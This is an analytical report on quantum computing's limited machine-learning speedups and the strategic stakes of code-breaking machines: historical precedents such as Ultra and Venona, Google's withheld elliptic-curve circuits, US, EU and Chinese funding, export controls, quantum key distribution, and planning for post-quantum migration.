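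Other claimed speedups disappeared because researchers found better classical algorithms. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. It assumed that the data were already stored in a structure that made them easy to load. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that a classical computer with a comparable data structure can solve the problem almost as well by random sampling, with at most a polynomial slowdown. Researchers extended the method to several other machine-learning problems in which a few patterns explain most of the data. HHL's speedup still stands for equations without such patterns.

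The evidence on training large AI models is also discouraging. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026) examines one proposal, which turns training into a huge system of linear equations for HHL, and finds that break-even lies beyond practical limits. If a tenth of the entries in each row of the system are nonzero, the quantum computer never catches up with a classical one. In one of the comparisons, it catches up only if the number of nonzero entries per row grows more slowly than the fifth root of the system's size, so a system 100,000 times as large could have less than ten times as many per row. This result covers only one method, but training in general suits quantum computers poorly because it applies simple arithmetic, which GPUs do in parallel, to enormous amounts of data.

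The prospects are better when the data are already quantum. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues used up to 40 qubits of a Google processor to show that a machine that can store quantum states and process them together can learn some of their properties from far fewer experiments than one that measures each state separately. This could help scientists who study quantum materials or sensors, but it would not help a model trained on text.

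## What would a state gain by getting there first?

The first state with a code-breaking quantum computer could read some of its rivals' best-kept secrets, possibly for years before they noticed. The gain would depend on how many important systems still used RSA and elliptic curves when the computer became operational. Since governments are already replacing both, the state would most likely gain a valuable source of intelligence, more useful for old secrets than for current ones. Lasting control over a rival's networks is possible but much less likely.

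### The case for a large advantage

American writers have often described quantum computing as a race with a decisive prize. In *Quantum Computing and Cryptography*, a paper for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Tibbetts (2019) cites some who compare it to the Space Race and others who compare it to the Allied breaking of the German Enigma and Japanese Purple ciphers in the Second World War. Tibbetts thinks these claims are considerably overstated and that the main problem is keeping today's secrets safe for decades.

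Glenn Gerstell, then the NSA's general counsel, warned in 2019 that a country might secretly acquire a quantum computer able to break encryption and keep its advantage for several years (quoted in Lindsay 2020, *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse*). Other countries would not know that their weapons systems and financial transactions were exposed. The country with the computer could also read encrypted traffic it had already stored.

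A state could gain more by combining these abilities than by using each alone. An attacker would learn from old messages which officials and systems matter. It could then use a forged login or software update to enter those systems and send false orders from a senior official's account. It could also leave hidden software behind or steal the secret keys of the post-quantum replacement. Replacing RSA afterwards would not remove an intruder already inside, so a short lead in code-breaking could lead to lasting access.

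But forging is much riskier than reading, because a forged update can expose the attacker, while decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's network. A state that wanted to keep its quantum computer secret would therefore forge rarely and give up much of the power that makes the argument alarming.

### Why the prize may be small and short-lived

Lindsay, a political scientist, calls the quantum threat a self-denying prophecy because its potential victims work harder to prevent it as it becomes more credible. His example is the British fear of bombers in the 1930s, which led the Royal Air Force to build the air defences that won the Battle of Britain.

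How much a machine could read depends on when it arrives, when the target switches to quantum-safe encryption and how long the target's secrets stay valuable. Suppose a foreign ministry switches at the start of 2030 and its secrets matter for 15 years:

| Machine starts work in January | Current traffic | Recordings still worth reading that day |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | readable for two years | 2013–2027 |
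| 2035 | safe | 2020–2029 |
| 2040 | safe | 2025–2029 |
| 2045 | safe | none |

Lindsay considered the first case the least likely and the last by far the most likely. At the time, the best estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million qubits, and he did not expect a machine that could do it within ten years. His ranking now looks too optimistic for long-lived secrets. If an agency finishes switching to post-quantum encryption in 2035 and has secrets that must last 20 years, all of them stay safe only if no such machine exists before 2055. Most experts in the Global Risk Institute survey expect one earlier. The middle cases, in which current traffic is safe but some recorded traffic is not, have become more plausible.

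Lindsay's other argument in *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020), which has lasted better, is that an intelligence agency must still analyse a vast number of decrypted messages and get useful judgements to decision-makers in time. An early quantum computer could break too few keys to produce that many messages, unless each key protected a great deal of traffic. Even then, software can now translate and search the messages, although it cannot ensure that ministers believe the resulting reports or act on them.

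States can also get many of the same secrets by bribery, hacking or hidden microphones, so a quantum computer is mainly valuable for the secrets those methods miss. If the target is a well-guarded government, these secrets might be very important, but they are only a small part of what it encrypts.

### What Ultra and Venona show

Ultra, the intelligence Britain obtained by breaking Enigma and other ciphers, is the best precedent for a large advantage. Germany kept using Enigma throughout the war. British commanders protected the secret by sending reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they had already located from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. Britain then hid its success for decades after the war.

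Ultra also supports Lindsay's doubts. In May 1941 it gave the British commander on Crete detailed warning of the German invasion, but Germany still took the island. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and for about ten months Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, could not read most of the submarines' messages.

The comparison between Enigma and a quantum computer fails in two ways. German commanders believed Enigma was secure, while today's governments have known about Shor's algorithm since 1994 and have had standard replacements for the encryption it threatens since 2024. Breaking an Enigma key also exposed far more traffic, because everyone on a network used the same settings for the day. Most modern web connections use fresh keys, which an attacker has to break separately.

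Venona is closer to "harvest now, decrypt later". The US Army could read some of the Soviet messages it intercepted in the 1940s because the senders had reused one-time pads, lists of random numbers that are safe only if used once. Lindsay notes that the Army had read only a small fraction of them when the Soviets discovered the problem and changed their system. The decrypted messages still helped expose the Cambridge Five spy ring and spies in the American atomic bomb project.

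The Soviet Union could protect its new messages but could not take back the ones already intercepted. States targeted with a quantum computer would have the same problem. Gerstell's argument depends on secrecy for current traffic and forgeries, but stored recordings would keep their value even if the machine were public knowledge. Secrecy can also limit how a state uses what it learns. Venona identified the physicist Theodore Hall as a Soviet source at Los Alamos, but he was never charged, partly because a trial could have revealed how the government knew.

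Venona, the American effort to decrypt Soviet telegrams, relied on a Soviet mistake and produced mostly fragments. A quantum computer could decrypt a whole conversation without such a mistake. But machine time would be scarce, and a modern agency would have to choose what to decrypt from an enormous archive, while the Venona codebreakers worked on only one government's telegrams.

### Would anyone know?

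*When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption* (Parker, 2023) gives four reasons why a secret code-breaking quantum computer is extremely unlikely. Its builders would have to stay ahead of a well-funded industry. They would need leading experts, whose disappearance from public research would attract attention. The machine might draw 125 megawatts, a significant fraction of a coal-fired power station's output. Commercial uses would probably become possible first, so companies would announce powerful machines before anyone could break codes.

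Parker, a physicist at the research organisation RAND, also describes how hard it was for Google to keep one result secret. In 2019 the company tried to hide its first claim of quantum advantage until publication, but a NASA employee accidentally posted the draft online. Although it was there for only a few hours, most experts in the field had read it before the official announcement.

Two of the four reasons are weaker now. The power estimate dates from when the standard design had 20 million qubits. If power use is proportional to the number of qubits, Gidney's design with about 900,000 would need less than six megawatts, and a government could easily hide that much power use in an ordinary data centre. The order in which applications will become possible is also less certain, because some useful chemistry calculations now appear to need larger machines than code-breaking does.

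The arguments about industry and staff still hold. A superconducting machine would also need very powerful refrigerators that use helium-3, a rare isotope with few suppliers, so foreign agencies could track purchases as well as people. But a state might not need a separate secret project, because it could take over a domestic company's machine or rent time on it under a classified contract. Other countries would then know that a capable machine existed, but not what the state was using it for.

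The historical evidence on secrecy is mixed. Lindsay doubts that anyone could repeat Bletchley Park's feat today, because agencies leak and private companies lead the research. He cites documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which show that the NSA's work on a quantum computer was part of an $80 million programme. That is much less than the $1.2 billion that Parker says American quantum start-ups had raised by 2023, so it does not suggest a large secret lead. But intelligence agencies have kept other code-breaking secrets for a long time. From 1970 until 2018, the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries, with West German intelligence as a partner for the first two decades.

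The Strategist's *Decrypting tomorrow's threats* takes the opposite view to Parker's and warns that quantum computing could advance as suddenly as nuclear research did. But the first bomb came more than six years after the discovery of fission, and physicists in several countries understood early what was possible. The nuclear precedent suggests that a quantum breakthrough might surprise the public but that rival governments would have some warning.

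A purely mathematical attack would be much easier to hide, because it would need no unusual equipment. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 became public only because the companies and governments chose to announce them.

### Google's withheld circuits

If attack methods are valuable to rival states, researchers have to decide whether to publish them. Google's quantum team had always published its own, but in March 2026 it withheld its improved circuits for breaking Bitcoin's elliptic curve and instead published their size and a zero-knowledge proof that they exist. Babbush and Neven (2026) explain in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company consulted the US government and wants other teams to do the same.

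A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives an example. A program reads two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the answer 5, with a proof that it ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

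In Google's proof, the secret input is the circuit and the public program is a simulator. The simulator runs the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, counts its qubits and gates, and stops if an answer is wrong or a count exceeds the stated limit. An ordinary computer can simulate the circuit because it performs ordinary arithmetic, which a quantum computer would run on a superposition of inputs.

The test inputs come from a random number generator whose starting value is computed from the circuit, so Google could not choose convenient inputs and then design a circuit to fit them. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have about a 4 in 10⁴⁰ chance of passing every test. One that failed on 0.1% would pass them all about once in 8,000 attempts, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate errors that rare.

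The proof covers only one addition of two curve points, the main step of the attack. The resources needed for the whole attack follow from well-known methods for repeating that step. The number of physical qubits is a separate estimate, and the proof is not evidence that anyone can build the machine.

Such a proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof of a better circuit that supposedly used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. One bug let operations avoid the gate counter, and another let the circuit erase qubits, which quantum gates cannot do. Google's original checker accepted the forgery. The company fixed the bugs, and its scientific result was unaffected. Any expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but a forger could have chosen more believable numbers.

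### Was withholding them worthwhile?

Babbush and colleagues compare their decision with the usual practice for software flaws, where researchers give companies time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. They think a long delay is justified because replacing elliptic curves takes years. Defenders still need to know how large a machine an attack would require, and the proof was meant to make that number credible, since unsupported claims could cause panic.

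Craig Gidney, who found the main improvement, now disagrees with the approach. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that colleagues doubted that publishing was wise, because some companies might not switch in time if a machine came soon. He thought the proof was a good compromise but did not expect the secret to last the year. It lasted two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He found the key ideas in Google's earlier papers, including one on an optimisation algorithm that uses the same kind of multiplication.

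Gidney gives three reasons why attempts to keep similar secrets will fail. Announcing that such a secret exists attracts people to the problem. Knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. And if quantum computers already existed, spies and criminals would learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. He concludes that researchers "should just publish openly".

Later events support him. Withholding the circuits did not stop other countries from learning how to design efficient ones. By 12 November, the contest that followed Google's paper had produced a circuit with 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 Toffoli gates per addition, according to Guang and colleagues. Google's version with the fewest gates used up to 2.1 million, although the contest set a slightly easier task. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026)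 describes another open design, from a team with Chinese state funding.

Withholding the method would have achieved little even if the secret had lasted longer, because a state able to build a machine with half a million qubits could also afford to hire people to design its circuits. Withholding a method makes more sense when a machine already exists and the new method would let it break keys in use. In that case, a private warning to those who need to replace their keys would be safer than a public proof, for the reason Gidney gives.

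Withholding research can also reveal progress. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, compares Google's decision with 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium a bomb would need but did not publish the result. Cryptographers he respects rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favour publishing. Valsorda, however, treats the comparison as a warning that the danger may be close. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, expects the best algorithms to stay unpublished from now on. He calls a blackout in academic publishing "a tell-tale sign", according to *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to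 urge a Soviet bomb programme.

### Could fear of a rival's machine cause a crisis?

A temporary advantage can tempt a state to act before the advantage disappears. Lindsay warns that a state with an unmatched ability to read its rivals' messages might try to turn that ability into military or economic gains. A rival that suspected the state had a code-breaking quantum computer might also act rashly, for example by sabotaging the laboratory or by treating genuine orders and warnings as forgeries.

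Code-breaking can calm a crisis too. A government that reads its rival's orders may learn that no attack is coming, or strengthen its defences in time to deter one. *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* considers the reverse danger, that aggressors with unbreakable communications could prepare surprise attacks. It finds this unlikely, as it does total code-breaking, because organisations make mistakes whatever technology they use. The larger danger may be that a rival wrongly believes a government has a code-breaking quantum computer, because the government cannot easily prove that it doesn't.

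Aaronson reports that some of the leading quantum computing companies see racing as the responsible choice, because they would rather a mostly American industry got there first in the open than Chinese or Russian intelligence in secret. He asks whether this reasoning is suspiciously convenient and compares it with the arguments AI companies use to justify their own race. The reasoning is also incomplete, because although a machine built in the open would give defenders a clear warning, building it faster would leave them less time to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography.

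Nuclear command would be the most dangerous target, but much of it may not be vulnerable to a quantum computer. The machine could not break AES-256 or discover a hand-delivered code, such as the one on the card that identifies the US president when giving a nuclear order. Lindsay warns that attackers could falsify the codes that protect weapons stockpiles, but they could do so only where those codes depend on public-key cryptography.

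Symmetric encryption is safe only if the keys were delivered safely. AES keys sent to a ship over a link protected by elliptic-curve cryptography are exposed to anyone who recorded the transmission, but keys delivered by courier are not. Military staff also use public-key cryptography to log on to classified and unclassified networks, so attackers might disrupt supplies or personnel systems without interfering with launch orders. Lindsay adds that low-bandwidth links, such as those between ships and the shore, may have trouble carrying the larger messages of post-quantum cryptography and could be among the last to change.

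Governments keep the details of these systems secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many depend on vulnerable key delivery. Systems that carry orders and early warnings are the most urgent to check for crisis stability, because a leader who doubts them may have only minutes to decide what to believe.

### Who would be left exposed?

If a state's main rivals switch to new cryptography, it can still use its quantum computer at full capacity against other targets. Suppose the machine breaks 26,000 elliptic-curve keys a year and the state divides them equally among 100 governments, or 260 each. If 50 of those governments switch, the state can break 520 keys a year from each of the rest.

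The rest would probably include many poorer states. Their citizens' phones and browsers often get post-quantum encryption through the same automatic updates as everyone else's. Government networks, identity cards and telephone exchanges are harder to upgrade, because they may depend on old imported equipment that the state cannot afford to replace. These states may have few secrets that matter to a great power's survival, but their negotiating positions on trade, mines and military bases could still be worth reading.

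Crypto AG is a discouraging precedent for states that buy post-quantum equipment today, because they also have to trust their supplier. The company's customers included governments in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, but the Soviet Union and China, the main targets of American intelligence, never bought its machines. The states left exposed were those that could not make their own ciphers and had to trust a foreign supplier.

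Rich states have a selfish reason to help their allies, who hold copies of their secrets. A defence plan shared among 30 governments is only as safe as the weakest network that carries it. An article in War on the Rocks, an American journal on security policy, proposes an international agreement to certify post-quantum products that work together and that outsiders can audit. This would help governments without their own cryptographers choose safe equipment. It would not pay for that equipment, so states that cannot replace theirs would remain exposed.

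## How are states and companies competing?

American companies have published the strongest hardware results and attract most of the private investment. European governments have announced more funding than the US government, but European start-ups struggle to raise enough money to grow. China works mainly through state laboratories and leads in quantum communication. Governments subsidise their own companies and limit what rivals can buy, and the United States has begun taking shares in the companies it funds.

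### Public and private money

The sums in headlines often describe very different things:

| Sum | Where | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| €50 billion | EU | target size of a proposed fund for several technologies |
| about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | China | 20-year target for a fund covering AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and more |
| about $15 billion | China | outside estimate of announced quantum funding |
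| over €11 billion | EU | investment reported for the five years to mid-2025 |
| €8.6 billion | EU | public quantum funding that governments have announced |
| €5.3 billion | US | the same, as counted by the European Commission |
| $2.013 billion | US | letters of intent, $775 million of it in final awards by September |

The two smaller European figures conflict, since governments can hardly have invested more (€11 billion) than they announced (€8.6 billion). The €8.6 billion comes from the Commission's proposal for a Quantum Act (Stanciuc, *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, 2026). The €11 billion comes from the EU's 2025 strategy (cited in Xinhua, *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry*, 2026). The smaller figure may leave out money from the EU's own budget.

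Funding totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. A ten-year programme worth €10 billion spends less per year than a five-year programme worth €6 billion. Some totals include quantum sensors and communication as well as computers, and none includes secret work. European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026) ranks the EU and its members second to China in public investment. That may be right, but China publishes no total, and some outside estimates are several times lower than $15 billion.

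The gap in private funding is clearer. Stanciuc reports that American quantum start-ups raised about €7 billion in 2025 and EU ones €1.1 billion. The Commission says that Europe attracts 5% of global private funding and the US 50%. If €7 billion were half of the world's total, Europe's share would be 8%, so the percentages probably cover a different year or use a different definition. On either measure, American companies raise at least six times as much as European ones.

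### Washington's shares and its large computer

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent to fund two chip foundries and seven makers of quantum computers, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* (2026). IBM's share is $1 billion, for a foundry that will make superconducting wafers. GlobalFoundries' share is $375 million, for a foundry serving several types of quantum computer, Manufacturing Dive reports. In return, the department takes a non-controlling minority stake in each company, which NIST (2026) calls a way to improve the return for taxpayers.

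The letters were not binding, as Quantum Computing Report points out. On 8 September the department signed final awards with five of the nine, worth up to $375 million for GlobalFoundries and up to $100 million each for Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. Hsiao (2026) calls this the largest federal bet yet on quantum computing in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*. The total was only 39% of the sum announced in May and did not include IBM's $1 billion.

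The government negotiated terms that strongly favored it. According to the securities filings cited in Ivezic's *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (2026), D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum handed over shares worth the full $100 million at signing, although about half of the cash depends on reaching milestones. The money is still a large sum for Rigetti, whose 2024 revenue was about $11 million.

The US government now has several roles that could conflict. It owns shares in some companies, tests their hardware through DARPA, decides which products they may export and will probably buy their machines. Three of the four companies that entered DARPA's final stage in October also received letters of intent in May. A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to want good test results, though this overlap doesn't suggest that the tests are biased.

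Executive Order 14413, which President Trump signed on 22 June, sets up an effort called QC-ADDS to build a quantum computer for scientific discovery at an Energy Department site and open it to researchers. The department had 90 days to set the specifications and list economically significant uses that existing computers can't handle, according to *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026). The order also calls for a plan to develop components in the United States, possibly through advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before it is made.

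Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026) describes the planned computer as cryptographically relevant, which is misleading. *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders* (Stimers, 2026) quotes its purpose as starting an "era of quantum-enabled scientific discovery". Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised an error-corrected machine before this administration ends in January 2029. A computer with 100 logical qubits could meet that promise but be far too small to break any key in use. However, the order tells the defence department to develop national security tools as part of the effort, so code-breaking may be a longer-term aim.

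### What the EU Quantum Act contains

The European Commission's announcement of 25 November, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, mentions only groundwork for a fund and names no sum. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave journalists a target of €50 billion. Kobie's *EU bets €50 billion on quantum sovereignty* (2026) describes this target as a €50 billion fund for quantum start-ups, but chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology companies could also draw on the fund, according to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026).

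The Act itself sets aside no money for quantum technology. The fund's size depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, which governments are still negotiating, and on how much national governments and private investors add. The European Parliament and the Council must also approve the Act.

The fund would still address a real problem, because companies that need more than the EU's existing schemes can invest often find it outside Europe. One scheme invests up to €30 million in a company and another up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The larger scheme has €5 billion in total, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. By comparison, PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in a single round in 2025. A new fund from the Paris investor Quantonation has only €220 million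 for all its investments, according to The Manila Times' *Europe urged to boost quantum investment amid funding gap* (2026).

Another difficulty besides money is that buyers wait for mature products while investors wait for buyers, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. The Act would address this through public procurement, by allowing public bodies to buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control or from partners that the EU has approved through international agreements. The rule would also cover subcontractors, and the Commission could demand EU-controlled suppliers for certain critical parts. GeekRadar adds that one imported component would not by itself disqualify a bid.

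European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would fail this test. IBM, which operates quantum computers in Germany and Spain, would need a US–EU agreement to keep selling to public bodies. The rule would give European manufacturers dependable customers, but it could leave public laboratories with weaker machines than American ones have. This risk is greatest now, while the best error-corrected hardware is American.

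### China's state laboratories

The Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published in October 2025, put quantum technology first in a list of future industries. Such plans set out what ministries, provinces and state banks should support, but they don't set a budget for each field, which is one reason nobody can add up the spending.

Much of China's quantum research takes place in Hefei, at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and a national laboratory that coordinates work across the country. Private technology companies have withdrawn. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023, and Baidu gave its own to a state-backed institute soon afterwards. Concentrating the work lets the state keep paying for a project without customers, but it leaves fewer independent teams to try other approaches if the favoured ones fail.

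In December 2025, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) published good results from a distance-7 surface code on a 107-qubit chip. Errors fell by a factor of 1.4 with each step up in code distance. Google had published the same kind of experiment a year earlier, with a factor of 2.14. The lag is short, but the difference in error reduction matters because lowering the error rate a thousandfold would take about 21 steps at USTC's rate, compared with nine at Google's.

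### People and suppliers

No country makes everything a quantum computer needs. Many American superconducting machines use refrigerators from Bluefors, a Finnish company. Those refrigerators need helium-3, which comes mainly from the decay of tritium in nuclear weapons programmes. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines need precise lasers, and German companies are among the main suppliers. Europe is therefore stronger in components than in complete computers.

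Companies also compete for control of suppliers. In January 2026 IonQ agreed to buy SkyWater, an American foundry that makes chips for IonQ's rival D-Wave. This helps explain why the US government is paying for foundries that can serve several companies. TechSpot's *The US government is betting $300 million* (2026) notes that the September awards are for engineering and manufacturing rather than software.

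Countries find it harder to keep skilled people at home than equipment. Pan Jianwei, who leads the USTC programme, did his doctorate in Vienna and then worked in Heidelberg. American universities award nearly half of their physics doctorates to students on temporary visas. Executive Order 14413 expands a counterintelligence team that warns companies and universities about espionage, and Egan and colleagues advise companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign staff. These measures can protect designs, but they may also drive away researchers American laboratories need.

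### Export controls and investment screening

In September 2024 the US began to require export licences for quantum computers that meet certain thresholds for qubit count and error rate, along with related equipment, software and know-how. Several allies, including Britain, France and Canada, adopted similar rules. A machine with 34 to 99 working qubits needs a licence if its two-qubit error rate is 0.01% or lower. That limit rises to 0.1% at 100 qubits and keeps rising for larger machines, so that less accurate ones are also covered. Any machine with 2,000 or more qubits needs a licence regardless of its error rate.

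These thresholds are aimed at future machines. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 ions and an error rate of about 0.08%, has too few qubits to be covered at the 0.1% error limit and too high an error rate to be covered at the stricter one. Google's Willow has 105 qubits but an error rate above 0.1%. Two of the world's most advanced processors therefore fall outside the thresholds, though other rules can still block a sale to a particular buyer.

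The same controls cover refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. The US also has a separate blacklist, the Entity List, and requires licences for nearly all exports to organisations on it. It added a Hefei quantum laboratory and the company QuantumCTek to the list in 2021, and 22 more Chinese organisations for quantum work in 2024.

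Governments can restrict their citizens' investments abroad and stop foreigners from buying domestic companies. Since January 2025, the US has barred its investors from funding Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make their critical parts. European Parliament Research finds that the EU's rules on foreign investment and on exports do not cover the same technologies, so a foreign buyer might be able to acquire an EU company whose products it could not import.

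### Do the controls slow China down?

Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the export controls, but its work on refrigerators provides some evidence. In 2021, three years before the general export rule, a team at the Institute of Physics in Beijing cooled a home-built prototype to about 11 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, cold enough for superconducting qubits. The rule therefore cannot have started the effort, although fear of restrictions may have. Chinese companies now sell such refrigerators. An early model from Origin Quantum removes 400 microwatts of heat, two thirds of the American export-control threshold.

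Chinese processors kept improving after the 2021 blacklisting, from 66 qubits that year to a 107-qubit chip with error correction in 2025. The export controls did not stop research at this scale. They may matter more for a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits, which would need far more cooling power and thousands of uniform components.

Export controls have a longer record in chipmaking equipment than in quantum computing. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers fell behind in making the smallest transistors, but the ban also gave Chinese toolmakers customers and state money. By 2025 a Chinese project had built a prototype that produced the light needed but no working chips. Controls can delay a rival by years when a machine is extremely hard to copy, but they can also create a future competitor. The refrigerators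 used to cool quantum computers are much easier to copy than lithography machines, so controls on them will probably cause a shorter delay.

Controls on refrigerators also do little to slow the development of neutral-atom computers, which can work without them. The smallest published designs for breaking an elliptic-curve key use neutral atoms, and a Wuhan company began selling a 100-qubit machine of this type in 2025. To slow this development, governments would have to control lasers and optical parts, which have many ordinary industrial uses.

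### Rival standards

States compete over defences too. Executive Order 14412 directs American officials to encourage other governments to adopt NIST's algorithms. China is preparing its own, and South Korea chose four of its own in January 2025. One motive is distrust of American standards, because in 2006 NIST standardised a random number generator that very probably contained an NSA back door, and withdrew it only in 2014. The worry is weaker for NIST's ML-KEM, because a mostly European team designed it and cryptographers around the world have examined it in public.

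National standards also protect domestic vendors, since foreign products need separate approval. They could make the world's cryptography more diverse, but both of South Korea's choices for key establishment use lattices.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) uses physics instead of mathematics to establish a shared key. The sender transmits single particles of light, each carrying a random bit in one of two incompatible encodings, and the receiver measures each one using an encoding picked at random. The two then announce which encodings they used, keep the bits for which the encodings matched, and compare a sample of them. An eavesdropper who measures the particles in transit unavoidably changes some of them, which causes errors in the sample. If there are too many errors, the sender and receiver discard the key.

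China has built far more quantum key distribution (QKD) infrastructure than anyone else. It launched the first QKD satellite, Micius, in 2016 and opened a 2,000-kilometre fibre line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. After the Snowden leaks, QKD offered protection that did not depend on foreign algorithms or on any mathematical assumption. Pan's group also already led the world in the field.

American, British, French and German security agencies nevertheless advise against relying on quantum key distribution (QKD). QKD doesn't prove who is at the other end, so users still need signatures or a secret shared in advance. It also needs special equipment, and researchers have broken commercial systems by exploiting flaws in their detectors. An attacker can stop it by disturbing the light.

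Distance is another problem. Good fibre loses about 99% of the light every 100 kilometres. If a sender emits a billion particles per second, about one every ten seconds survives 500 kilometres, and one every 3,000 years survives 1,000. Ordinary amplifiers can't help, because they would have to copy the particles' states. The Beijing–Shanghai line therefore has 32 stations. The intermediate ones decrypt the key and send it on, so anyone who controls one of them can read it.

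November's quantum algorithm for structured lattices gives supporters of QKD a new argument, since no such algorithm could break QKD's key exchange. But a government worried about lattices can combine ML-KEM with a code-based method in software, or deliver AES keys by courier to its most important sites. QKD makes the most sense on a few short, fixed links whose owner can pay for the equipment and guard both ends. The EU is also building a QKD network, partly to develop a European industry, although some member states' agencies have doubts.

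### Who gains and who loses?

Hardware makers gain from subsidies long before they have a useful product. But the American awards cover five types of qubit, and customers are unlikely to need all five in the long run, so some of these companies will probably fail or sell themselves to rivals. Suppliers of refrigerators, lasers and control electronics are safer because they can sell to makers of several competing types, although they lose Chinese customers because of export controls.

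Cloud providers can rent out other companies' quantum computers and change suppliers when a better machine appears. They also gain from the move to post-quantum cryptography, because customers can leave much of the work to them. The main threat to American providers is the EU's procurement rule, if it covers quantum computing bought as a service.

Regulation creates demand for security vendors' products whether or not anyone builds a code-breaking quantum computer. A planned federal rule would require American contractors to meet NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. The draft EU Act would set post-quantum requirements for certain public purchases that start six months after it takes effect. Much of the new cryptography comes free in software updates, so vendors will make their profits from inventorying customers' existing cryptography, selling certified hardware and replacing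 old equipment. Vendors whose devices can't be updated will lose customers, and Western sellers of quantum key distribution (QKD) face official advice against using their main product.

Banks mostly face costs. They have to replace the cryptography in payment terminals, cash machines and links to other banks, and customers will notice no improvement. Quantum computers offer banks little benefit so far, because the speedups for most financial calculations are too small to justify the expense. Large banks can spread the cost and invest in the technology, as JPMorganChase has done with Quantinuum. Small banks depend on the same few banking software suppliers and can upgrade only as fast as those suppliers do.

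## How should a threat with an uncertain date be weighed?

An organisation can decide what to protect without knowing when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist, by comparing the cost of acting early with the harm this would prevent and allowing for the chance that the harm never comes. By that test, post-quantum key establishment is worth turning on almost everywhere software supports it. Replacing expensive equipment early makes sense mainly to protect valuable, long-lived secrets and signing keys that many devices trust.

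### Mosca's inequality

Under Michele Mosca's rule, some data will be exposed if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years migration takes, and z is the number of years until a CRQC exists.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and its migration to quantum-resistant encryption takes seven. The last record sent with the old encryption leaves in year 7 and must stay secret until year 22. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 25, none of the records sent with it still need to be secret. If the computer arrives in year 18, the records sent before year 3 no longer need protection, but anyone who intercepted and stored the later ones can read them. If it arrives in year 12, everything the hospital sends before it finishes migrating is exposed.

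The latest safe date for finishing the migration is therefore z − x years from now. If the machine arrives in year 12, that date passed three years ago. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) describes waiting as a decision to expose long-lived data, though people often treat uncertainty about z as a reason to wait.

### Replacing the date with probabilities

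Nobody knows z, so a planner needs the chance that it is less than x + y. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fits a curve to the expert survey by Mosca and Piani. The chance of a machine within t years is

1 − e^(−(t/α)^β)

with α = 17.9 and β = 1.91 for the survey's lower averages, and α = 13.2 and β = 1.43 for the upper ones. The table applies this curve to some illustrative cases.

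| Example | x | y | x + y | Chance of a machine by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment session | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6–17% |
| Software-signing key that the maker can replace remotely | 0 | 7 | 7 | 15–33% |
| Medical record | 15 | 7 | 22 | 77–88% |
| Software-signing key fixed in a device | 20 | 3 | 23 | 80–89% |
| Child's medical record | 30 | 7 | 37 | 98–99% |

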